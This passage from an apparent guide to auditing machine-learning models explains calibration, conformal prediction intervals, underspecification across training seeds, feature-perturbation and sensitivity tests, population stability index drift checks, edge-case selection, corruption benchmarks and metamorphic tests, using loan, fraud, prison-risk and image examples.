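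A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If model A declares every payment legitimate with 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time and its ECE is zero. For rare events, auditors do better to bin payments by predicted probability of fraud, compare each bin's prediction with its actual share of frauds, and look closely at the bins near the cut-off. Suppose a model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 payments a 0.5% chance of fraud when 3% of them are fraudulent. This adds only 0.25 percentage points to the ECE. But all 1,000 payments fall below the 1% cut-off, so the bank lets through 30 frauds and loses 30,000 euros. Flagging them all would have cost 9,700 euros.

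### Prediction intervals

When a model predicts a number, an auditor can ask for a range that should contain the true value. PiML produces these ranges with a method called conformal prediction. In its demonstration, the model predicts bicycle rentals and the goal is for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. PiML splits the test set into parts of 40%, 20% and 40%.

PiML uses the first part to train a second model to predict the range of the main model's errors. For 8 a.m., the second model might predict that the true number usually lies between 30 below and 40 above the main model's prediction. This range may be too narrow, so PiML corrects it using the next 20% of the test set. For each case, it calculates a score for how far the actual error falls outside the predicted range, which is negative if the error falls inside. It then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. The correction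 is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 199 cases, that is the 180th score.

If the correction is 5 and the main model predicts 200 rentals at 8 a.m., the final range is 165 to 245 (200 − 30 − 5 to 200 + 40 + 5). PiML uses the last 40% of the test set to check that about 90% of the ranges contain the true number and to measure their average width.

The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. If this holds, when the new case's score is ranked with the 199 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It therefore has at least a 180-in-200 chance of being no larger than the correction, which is the guaranteed 90%. This works even if the main model is poor, but the ranges will be wide.

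The guarantee doesn't hold if the assumption is false. Suppose the rental company halves its prices and demand doubles. The model's errors grow, but the ranges are still based on the old errors, so they may contain the true number far less than 90% of the time. PiML's check would not reveal this, because it uses cases from the same test set. An auditor should also measure coverage on recent data from actual use.

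Even when the assumption holds, 90% coverage is an average over all cases. Coverage could be 95% at night and 70% during rush hour, so important groups are worth checking separately.

PiML has no comparable method for yes-or-no predictions, and its guide describes this part of the toolbox as still under development. For now, it measures uncertainty as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's own predicted probability. This value is highest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%, so a fraud model that is confidently wrong looks reliable.

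### Models that score alike and behave differently

All these measures describe one trained model, but an underspecified training process could have produced many others with the same test score. The best-known demonstration is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting parameters.

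On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated images, the spread was 2.4 points. Developers could not have used the ordinary test to predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues also trained models to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models were similarly calibrated on images from camera types in their training data, but their calibration differed on images from a type that was missing from it. The researchers recommend stress tests, which check the particular properties a model will need in use.

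Underspecification can mislead people who compare models. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in medical imaging. They assumed that changing the seed typically moves a model's score by about one point, a middling value in the studies they collected. Under that assumption, one model has to lead another by more than three points before anyone can be confident it is better. Enlarging the test set does not make a one-point lead conclusive, because the uncertainty comes from training. The seed effects were measured on datasets of only a few hundred cases and may be smaller on large ones. Still, an auditor who compares a model with a benchmark, as AI Qualify does, should ask for several training runs of each.

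People affected by a model's decision have reason to care whether another equally good model would have decided differently. Frohnapfel and colleagues measure this with a conflict ratio. The developer trains many models of similar accuracy and calculates, for each person, the share that disagree with the majority. If 120 of 200 models approve a loan and 80 refuse it, the applicant's conflict ratio is 0.4. At the maximum of 0.5, the models split evenly, so the decision depends entirely on which one the lender happened to keep.

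Auditors who change only the seed and the settings can badly underestimate this conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues made artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so they knew what the ratios should be. When they trained 10,000 models on identical data, the models agreed far too often. Just 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, came much closer to the correct ratios. Auditors therefore need the training data and code to run this test, or have to rely on the developer to run it.

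The auditor also has to decide which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten points of the best one's accuracy. That tolerance is generous, since a lender would probably reject the weakest of these models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the right tolerance as dependent on the application.

Similarly accurate models may not disagree much. Singh and Castillo compared 78 prison models with similar error rates and found that two picked at random agreed about 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, even though they gave very different weights to the same features. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as lower scores for rehabilitation, may have ruled out some models that would have disagreed.

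Language models show the same sensitivity to chance. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small model several times with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed during their original training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

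Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. If every copy of the pneumonia model had learned to detect hooks, the conflict ratios would be low.

### Whether the specification is right

Models can also agree on the wrong reading of an instruction. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a study by Richter and Papadakis in which code-writing models settled on one reading of an ambiguous request for a program and kept to it across runs. That reading was wrong on 18 to 32% of the tasks in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Running the model again would only have produced more programs with the same mistake, so a developer could not have detected the ambiguity by looking for differences between runs.

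Richter and Papadakis could count these mistakes because the benchmark came with hidden tests based on the correct reading. Auditors of fraud or prison models rarely have such tests. They measure models against labels, costs and requirements that they take as given, so no metric can show whether these match what people wanted. AI Qualify lets users define what counts as right and wrong, but a model can score well against a bad definition.

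The labels are a good place to look for such mistakes. Some tools for predicting reoffending learn from records of re-arrest. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between groups. A model could therefore predict re-arrest perfectly and still predict reoffending poorly. Return to prison can also be a misleading label, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence.

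Singh and Castillo dealt with this by writing the legal definition of reoffending as rules for a computer. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples of the resulting labels and explained any errors, and the two sides revised the rules until they agreed. An auditor could similarly ask the bank's fraud investigators to review payments labelled legitimate, since some of these will be frauds that nobody reported.

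Expert review can correct a label, but it can't settle how much weight each kind of error deserves. Singh and Castillo's replacement for RisCanvi gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They defend this with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and acknowledge that it misses more reoffenders than some alternatives would. Someone who put public safety first could prefer the highest score, given the same results. An auditor can tell the prison service how many errors of each kind to expect from either policy, but the service has to choose which policy to use.

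## How is the stability of input features measured?

Auditors measure feature stability by changing a model's input variables, one at a time or together, and checking how much its output or performance changes. The smaller the change, the more stable the model. Even a model that solves the right problem can go wrong because of an input error, such as a mistyped income. The test is easy to run, but the result depends heavily on how the auditor chooses to change the inputs.

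### The basic test

To test income in the loan model, the auditor adds a small random error to the income on every held-out application and leaves the other features unchanged. The auditor runs the model again and records how much each prediction and the model's performance changed. Because one set of random errors may have an unusually small effect, the auditor repeats this many times, then restores the original incomes and tests the next feature.

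The test in PiML's *Robustness* page makes ten repeats and reports performance at each noise level. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, concentrate on the output instead. They work in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, and "covariate" is a statistician's word for an input feature. They make K disturbed copies of each application and calculate its volatility:

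volatilityᵢ = √( Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² / K ),

where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for application i and ŷᵢₖ is its prediction for the k-th disturbed copy. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 30% chance of default, and four disturbed copies get 28%, 31%, 30% and 35%. The squared changes are 4, 1, 0 and 25, their mean is 7.5, and the volatility is about 2.7 percentage points. The average over all applications is the model's volatility score.

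An auditor needs to measure both accuracy and how many decisions change when noise is added to the inputs. If noise corrects 40 wrong decisions and reverses 40 right ones, accuracy stays the same even though 80 applicants get a different decision.

PiML's test assumes that the right answer stays the same when the input changes. This is reasonable for a mistyped income, because the applicant's actual finances haven't changed. But if the noise represents a real loss of income, a good model should change its prediction.

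### The kind and size of the noise

For numeric features, both methods scale the noise to the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Noise of "5%" therefore means 5% of the standard deviation, not 5% of the applicant's income as in the lender's claim. If incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000 euros, the typical error is 1,500 euros, which is 2.5% of an income of 60,000 euros but 10% of an income of 15,000. To test the claim as worded, the auditor has to scale the error to each applicant's income and cap it at 5%.

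A few very large values in a feature cause another problem by inflating the standard deviation. PiML offers an alternative that moves each value up or down the ranking. In its example, ten records have the values 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. A record with the value 3 is at position 0.7 in the ranking. Noise of 0.12 moves it to 0.82, which rounds to 0.8, where the value is 40. The new value occurs in the data, but few people would consider a change from 3 to 40 small.

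Prakash R and colleagues also offer an adaptive method, which adds less noise where the data are dense and more where they are sparse. At the same nominal noise level of 5%, it gave volatility scores about 70% lower than uniform noise for all three models they tested. An audit report that gives only the noise level therefore omits the method of adding noise, which can change the result threefold.

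Some disturbances leave the input unchanged. If a feature takes only whole numbers, such as months of late payment, the auditor has to round the disturbed value, which removes any change smaller than 0.5. Prakash R and colleagues used larger noise for such features to avoid this. For a categorical feature, such as type of home, PiML picks a share of the records and redraws their categories in proportion to how common each one is. Many records draw the category they already had, so with three categories that make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data, "30% noise" changes only about 20% of the records. It is worth checking how many inputs a test altered before calling the model stable.

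Categories also have no natural distance between them. Prakash R and colleagues treat two categories as close if their average outcomes are similar. In their data on credit card customers in Taiwan, 23.5% of customers with a university education defaulted, compared with 25.6% of those who stopped at high school and 7.7% of those marked "others". Changing "university" to "high school" therefore counts as a small disturbance, and changing it to "others" counts as a large one. The researchers acknowledge that this is a substitute for expert judgement, since two groups can default equally often for unrelated reasons.

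They recommend keeping the noise small overall. A useful model must respond to large changes in important features, so volatile output under heavy noise is weak evidence that it lacks robustness.

### Combinations that could not occur

Permutation, a common way to disturb a feature, shuffles its values among the records. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that this can produce records of retired children and of people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contained no records like these, so the model has to extrapolate, and its errors on them are poor evidence of how it will perform on real people.

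Borgonovo and colleagues suggest shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. To disturb savings, an auditor would predict each applicant's savings from the other features, such as income and age, then shuffle the differences between actual and predicted savings and add them back to the predictions. A rich applicant's savings would change somewhat but remain plausible for a rich applicant. Some results can still fall outside the range of the data, so the researchers first transform each feature to follow a bell curve and reverse the transformation afterwards. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the old ones if the Gaussian copula, a model of how features depend on each other, describes the data.

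Unrealistic tests can make a model look more robust than it is. The Taiwan data include six monthly bills for each customer, which tend to rise and fall together. When Prakash R and colleagues added noise to every numeric feature independently, the errors in the bills partly cancelled out. Volatility was 12% to 17% higher, depending on the model, when the noise preserved the correlations. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports a larger effect with attack methods. A model built with the software CatBoost scored 83 for robustness against attacks that didn't account for the constraints of tabular data, but only 65 against attacks that did.

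### When single tests miss the danger

Suppose a model approves a loan if income exceeds €50,000 or savings exceed €20,000. An applicant has an income of €60,000 and savings of €30,000. A fault in the data feed can replace either figure with zero.

| Income received | Savings received | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | Approve |
| 0 | 30 | Approve |
| 60 | 0 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | Refuse |

An auditor who spoiled one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters for this applicant, so Deloitte's tool includes joint tests. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 23 features in the Taiwan data form 253 pairs and over eight million combinations of all sizes.

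Sensitivity indices summarise these joint effects without listing them. They divide up the variance of the output Y, a measure of how much it varies when the inputs vary at random. For feature Xᵢ, with X₋ᵢ standing for all the other features, the two standard indices are

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

total-effect index: Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y).

*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that the first-order index is the share of the variance that fixing Xᵢ would remove, on average. The total-effect index is the share that would remain, on average, if everything except Xᵢ were fixed, so it includes all of Xᵢ's interactions with other features.

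Suppose the fault independently erases each of the applicant's figures with a probability of 10%. Let Y be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. A refusal requires both figures to be erased, so its probability is 1% and the variance of Y is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

The first-order index of income measures the share of the variance in refusals that income explains on its own. The chance of refusal is 10% if income is missing and zero if it is present. The variance of these two chances is 0.1² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so the index is 0.0009 / 0.0099, or about 9%.

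The total-effect index is based on the variance that remains in the decision once the auditor knows whether the applicant has savings. If savings are present, the loan is approved, so the variance is zero. If they are missing, which happens 10% of the time, the decision depends on income and has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average variance is therefore 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, and dividing it by the total variance of 0.0099 gives an index of about 91%.

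Savings also has a first-order index of 9% and a total-effect index of 91%. The gap reveals a danger that testing each feature alone missed. A total effect above the first-order effect means that a feature interacts with others, according to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025). The gap does not identify which features those are.

In practice, auditors estimate the total effect with a variant of the basic test. They redraw one feature at random, halve the average squared change in the output, and divide by the output's variance. This works because the other features vary too, so some starting points already have missing savings. A common method needs N × (d + 2) runs for d features and N random starting points. With 23 features and 1,000 starting points, that is 25,000 runs, which a loan model can finish quickly.

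These indices assume that the features vary independently, but real faults often affect several features together. If income and savings come from the same feed and fail together 10% of the time, the applicant's chance of a wrongful refusal is 10%, compared with 1% in the example. An auditor should find out which features share a source and disturb them as a group.

### Important features and disruptive features

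Feature importance usually means how much a model relies on a feature for its predictions. Deloitte finds it reasonable to test only the most important features in linear models, where these tend to be the most disruptive. An error in a feature in these models moves the score by the size of the error times the feature's weight. Deloitte warns that the relationship between importance and disruption is less straightforward in neural networks and tree-based models.

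A decision tree checks input values against a series of thresholds, such as whether income is above 50, and an ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. The output changes only when a value crosses one of these thresholds. Even if income were the most important feature in the model, an error of 5% would not affect an applicant at 60 if the nearest threshold were 50. A minor feature could disrupt more decisions if many applicants were close to one of its thresholds. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) similarly distinguishes ordinary importance scores, which describe the model as a whole, from the amount of change that a prediction can withstand, which differs from one input to the next. The paper's method can also guarantee that no change to a single feature within a given range will alter the output.

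Trees can also behave oddly between thresholds. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as a place where the output flips and then flips back as one feature rises slightly. In the paper's example, a university rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. In a model trained on a public breast cancer dataset, the researchers found a narrow range where the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again as the cells became more deformed. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. The researchers found glitches in almost every model they examined. Testing with random noise could easily miss such a narrow range, so they search with an exact optimisation method, which usually took less than about an hour and a half, even on large models.

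A flipped decision isn't always a fault. Chandra and colleagues examined 258 cases in which a small change altered another model's answer. In 35 of them, nearby training examples had different labels, so a decision boundary there was expected. In 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, which makes the flip suspicious. The other 86 had too few nearby examples to judge.

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, measure how widespread this sensitivity is. The trees' thresholds divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a single output. Their tool estimates how many regions have a counterpart that differs only in some chosen features but gets a substantially different output. The count fell when they regularised the models, which means training them in a way that discourages complexity. However, the count gives every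 region equal weight, including regions where no real applicant would fall.

### What the tests found on credit data

Prakash R and colleagues compared three models for predicting default on the Taiwan data: a generalised linear model (the family that includes logistic regression), boosted trees and a neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. The volatility scores below are from tests that added correlated noise of 5% to the numeric features. They seem too large to be average changes in a probability under such mild noise, so only the comparison between models is informative.

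| Model | AUC on test data | Drop from training data | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.422 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.521 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.027 | 0.499 |

The boosted trees had the best AUC, but it fell the most between training and test data, a sign of overfitting. They were also the most volatile when the researchers disturbed numerical features. When the researchers disturbed sex, education and marital status instead, the boosted trees were the most stable, and the neural network, which relied more on these features, was the least. A bank's conclusion about the stability of the boosted trees would therefore have depended on which type of feature it tested.

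To find the source of the volatility, the researchers then compared the 10% of customers with the most volatile predictions to everyone else and disturbed one feature at a time. The latest bill stood out, so they plotted the model's average prediction against the size of that bill. A steep but smooth slope means the model is sensitive to the feature, perhaps rightly, while a jagged line means it has probably learned noise. The line was jagged for the boosted trees and followed a similar but smoother pattern for the neural network. To reduce the problem, the researchers suggest forcing the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises, where that makes sense.

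They still preferred the boosted trees, because these were the most accurate and not much more volatile than the others. The comparison only ranks the models, because the study sets no limit on acceptable volatility.

PiML's guide demonstrates its test on a model of bicycle rentals, and error grows with noise, as expected. The user can repeat the test on the 30% of cases that the model predicts worst. Error is far higher on these cases, but it would be high even without noise, so the fair comparison is with the model's error on the same cases before noise is added.

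### Newer models for tables

Tabular foundation models need a different kind of test. Developers train them once, on a large collection of tables. A bank, for example, then gives the model a table of past loans with their outcomes and new applications without outcomes, and the model predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested the tabular model TabPFN on artificial data in which only two columns were informative. The model stayed accurate when they added random columns to widen the table to 512, and it performed well when they mislabelled up to 35% of the rows. These results are useful for a bank with untidy records, but the researchers did not alter the values in the two informative columns, so the experiment does not show how a mistyped income would affect the model's predictions.

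*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that three such models had nearly equal accuracy, between 85% and 87% across 49 datasets, but different weaknesses. TabPFN acts as if it takes a vote among similar past cases, so changing the labels of the most influential cases corrupts its predictions. TabICL acts as if it compares each new case with the average of each class, and distorting the distances between values harms it more. For these models, a robustness claim has to cover errors in the table of past loans as well as errors in the new application.

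There is still little evidence on ordinary input noise. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a developer's report on another model of this type, acknowledges that existing benchmarks don't fully show how these models respond to disturbances. In the report's own noise tests, on artificial data, the model stayed ahead of its competitors, but this doesn't show how much accuracy it lost.

### Stability over time

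"Feature stability" has another meaning in monitoring. Woods (2022), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, uses it for how much important features vary over time and advises organisations to track them. Banks often do this with the population stability index, or PSI, which compares the shares of a population in different groups at two dates:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share in group i when developers built the model, aᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half the applicants used to be employees and half self-employed, and the split is now 70 to 30.

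| Group | Then | Now | Difference | ln(now / then) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| Self-employed | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |

The population stability index (PSI) is 0.169, so the lender should investigate. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 warrants investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs to be rebuilt.

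These cut-offs have little justification. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to an example that Lewis published in 1994 and call them arbitrary. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

PSI depends heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of groups − 1) / (number of applicants). With 10 groups and 50 applicants, that is 9/50 = 0.18, which is in the range that calls for investigation. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples exceeded 0.25 although the population was the same. With 500 applicants and a real shift of 0.1, almost none did. The researchers count this as a failure to detect change, but a cut-off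 of 0.25 implies that a shift of 0.1 will usually go unflagged, so whether it is a failure depends on how much harm such a shift does. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* accordingly recommends choosing the cut-off for each use.

PSI can become infinite when a group is empty. This happened when Prakash R and colleagues compared volatile customers with the rest, because one rare category of late payment had no volatile customers. Potgieter and colleagues leave out groups that are now empty, which would have given a PSI of about 0.85 on the same figures. Auditors should say how they handled empty groups.

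Even a well-measured PSI shows only that the mix has changed. A move from 50/50 to 30/70 also gives 0.17, though it could have the opposite effect on defaults. If the model ignores employment status, neither move affects its predictions. If self-employed people start defaulting more often while their share stays the same, the PSI is zero.

### Features that predict by coincidence

A feature can be stable in all these senses and still predict well only by coincidence. Suppose the loan data include the branch that handled each application, and one branch had many defaults because a local factory closed. The branch code will predict default in the training data and in a random test set, but it may be useless once the town recovers.

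Auditors can start by listing features with no sensible connection to the outcome, then shuffle each one's values to see whether the model relies on it, and then retrain the model without it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) favours methods that retrain, because shuffling alone can mislead when features are related. Suppose a lender's model loses three points of accuracy when the branch code is shuffled, but only 0.2 points when it is retrained without the code. The original model relies on the branch code, but the other features contain nearly the same information, so the lender can drop the code with little loss of accuracy.

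Neither result proves that the link is a coincidence, since a branch might serve a permanently poorer area. The auditor needs data in which the suspected link no longer holds, such as loans from later years or other towns. If the branch code improves predictions only in the original data, the link was probably a coincidence. For images, the auditor can break the link by editing them, for instance by painting over the hooks in the X-rays. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) similarly warns that shifting images of traffic signs by a few pixels would ruin the performance of boosted trees that had misclassified less than 1% of the test images. The trees had learned the brightness of particular pixels instead of the shapes of the signs.

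### Why explanations cannot prove a cause

Explanation methods, which attribute a share of each prediction to each feature, are a quicker way to find suspicious features. If they attribute most of a loan refusal to the branch code, that feature is worth investigating. But the attribution doesn't establish that the branch caused the refusal, much less that it causes default.

Two methods can give different results for a model that everyone understands, and both can be correct, because they measure different things. The applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 30 gets a loan because either figure is enough. A method that removes one feature at a time gives both features zero credit, since the decision never changes. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, gives each of them half the credit.

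Explanations can also be unstable. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports research showing that most popular methods for highlighting the influential parts of a neural network's input can be made to produce arbitrary explanations. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values, can rely on the model's outputs for impossible inputs, as free shuffling does. If two almost identical applications get the same decision but different main reasons, an auditor has no good grounds for choosing either. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) proposes a test that compares explanations for neighbouring inputs and flags the unreliable ones.

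A stable explanation is better evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether a feature causes the outcome. Another model that predicts equally well may give the same feature a different weight, as with the Catalan prison models. To find out whether low savings cause default, the lender would need evidence about borrowers, such as what happened to repayments when savings changed for some unrelated reason.

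## How are rare, unusual and shifted inputs tested?

Tests of feature stability alter an existing application, but some applications are unusual before anyone changes them, such as one from a high earner with no credit history. Others look ordinary individually but arrive in an unfamiliar mix, for example after a recession or from a new town. The model may fail in either case even though nobody is attacking it, so auditors have to find, make or collect inputs that would reveal these failures.

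### Why random test data contain few edge cases

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has a high income but no credit history. A random test set of 1,000 applications has a 37% chance of containing no such applicant. A set of 10,000 would contain about ten, but a model that got all ten wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues at Google (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that testing against a reference dataset steers developers away from rare and unusual inputs. Average accuracy depends mostly on common inputs, and it counts every error equally, whether a self-driving car's model misclassifies a can in the road or a pedestrian. A developer who wants a higher average therefore has little reason to ask what the remaining errors have in common. The researchers make the same criticism of tests on shifted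 data, which also estimate an average error rate, but on a different dataset. They recommend borrowing from software engineering, where testers write down particular cases that must work, rank them by the harm a failure would do, and record which ones pass.

The paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how developers behave. Hand-picked cases also don't show how often a failure will happen in use. If the lender's model fails on eight of ten invented high earners, the lender knows the model has a problem but not how many customers it affects. Auditors need random data to estimate how often failures happen and hand-picked cases to expose them, and should report the two results separately.

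### Searching the test set for weak spots

The easiest edge cases to obtain are those already in the test set. Bank validators look for them by splitting the data by one or two features, and PiML's resilience test offers four other ways to pick out a difficult part of the test set.

PiML's "worst sample" scenario sorts the test cases by the size of the model's error and keeps the worst 10% or more. The model's score on these cases means little, because they were chosen for their large errors. It is more useful to compare them with the rest, feature by feature, as PiML does next. In its demonstration on the Taiwan credit data, the worst 30% differed most from the rest in a repayment-status feature, with a population stability index of about 0.55. An auditor would then examine customers by repayment status. PiML can also pick the worst cases within each band of that feature, to show whether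 they differ in any other way.

The "hard sample" scenario identifies difficult cases using models other than the one being tested. PiML trains a boosted-tree model on the training data and marks the 30% of test cases on which it does worst. It then trains a second boosted-tree model to distinguish the marked cases from the others, and ranks every case by its predicted probability of being marked. Every model tested gets the same ranking, which allows a fairer comparison between models, but the ranking reflects which cases are hard for boosted trees. PiML's demonstration tests a boosted-tree model this way, which may partly explain why that model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

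For the "outer sample" scenario, PiML measures the distance from each test case to the average of the training data and keeps the farthest cases. This finds extreme values but can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a 25-year-old who has almost paid off a mortgage. The "worst cluster" scenario uses the K-means algorithm to sort the training cases into up to ten groups with similar features. PiML then measures the model's performance on the test cases that fall into each group and keeps the group with the worst result.

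All four scenarios only select from the existing test set, so they cannot cover a kind of input that the set lacks, such as a high earner without a credit history.

An auditor who searches many groups will also find some that look weak by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for everyone and the auditor checks 100 separate groups of 20 people. The chance that at least one group scores 70% or lower is about two in three. The auditor should therefore confirm any apparent weakness on fresh data.

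Collections of past errors can also make a new model look more robust than it is. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker models. Similarly, a lender that builds its library of edge cases from an old model's mistakes should expect a new model to do well on them, even if the new model has just as many weaknesses elsewhere.

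### Graded corruptions

With images, testers can make difficult inputs by adding blur, noise or artificial weather. The best-known collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies such corruptions at five levels of severity to test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The usual score is

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

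where P(f(c(x)) = y) is the probability that model f still gives the right label y after corruption c has altered image x. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that nobody can be certain how often each corruption occurs in practice. The equal weights in the average are therefore a convenience, and an auditor who knows the factory's cameras should choose others.

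An average score can also hide a large drop under one type of image change. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) reports on a model that labels the objects in a picture. The model scored 84.5 on clean images and 82.0 under the most severe change in contrast, but under random noise its score fell from 82.3 at the lowest level to 47.5 at the highest.

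It helps to express the severity of a test in physical units, because a label like "Level 5" means little to the people who will use the model. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) tests a radiotherapy planning model on scans shifted by 3 to 5 millimetres and rotated by 2 to 5 degrees, chosen to match the errors that remain after staff position a patient. A hospital can compare those figures with its own records.

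Snow and fog are harder to imitate than blur. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add them gradually, along with changes of style such as painting or cartoon. It tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 kinds of change and recorded each model's failure point, the smallest change at which it gets an image wrong. The models' rankings depended on the severity of the change. One model did best when images looked slightly like paintings but fell behind others when the effect was strong, so testing at a single level could have led to choosing the wrong model.

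Auditors should also look at the failed images. Many failures on cartoon-style images occurred abruptly at the same level. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to the ImageNet class "comic book", and a person might give the same answer.

### Data from new sites and periods

Real data from another hospital or a later year contain changes that nobody thought to simulate. An auditor can test for some of these changes with existing records by holding out a whole branch, or the most recent year, instead of a random sample. The lender might train on loans up to 2023 and test on those from 2024. It has to wait for the results, because defaults on new loans take time to appear.

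Developers often have no test data from other sources. *EMFE* (2026) describes a classifier for malaria-infected cells that its developers tested by altering images in seven ways, including shifting the colours and compressing the images heavily. They warn that this does not replace testing on images from other microscopes, cameras and laboratories. Real collections can be tiny. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions one set of 101 foggy street scenes. If a model classified 80% of 101 images correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 72% to 88%.

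It is also hard to tell why a model does poorly at a new site, because the patients, the equipment and the people who label the images may all have changed at once. Dünkel and colleagues had this problem when a classifier did worse on real bad-weather photographs than on their generated ones. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in quality and size. Artificial tests can help identify the cause by changing one thing at a time.

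### Metamorphic tests

Most of these tests need the right answer for each input. Auditors often don't have it for edge cases, since nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid a loan. A metamorphic test doesn't need the right answer because it checks a relation between two outputs. AIMOS, one of the tools Awadid and Robert describe, checks such relations.

In the loan example, a lower income should never turn a refusal into an approval. To test this, the auditor takes applications that the model refuses, lowers the income on each, and recalculates any feature that depends on income, such as the loan as a percentage of income. The auditor then runs the model again and counts the approvals. If the model refuses an applicant at €40,000 and approves the same applicant at €38,000, at least one decision conflicts with the lender's policy, although the test doesn't identify which.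 The glitches that Chandra and colleagues found in tree models are violations of this kind.

Other relations require the output to stay the same. For example, a weld inspection model should give the same result for a photograph and its mirror image.

A useless model that refuses everyone would pass the income test. The relation that the test assumes also has to be true. If the lender runs a subsidised scheme for people on low incomes, a lower income can properly lead to approval, so the auditor would have to exclude those loans.

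### Proving a specification with AuditAI

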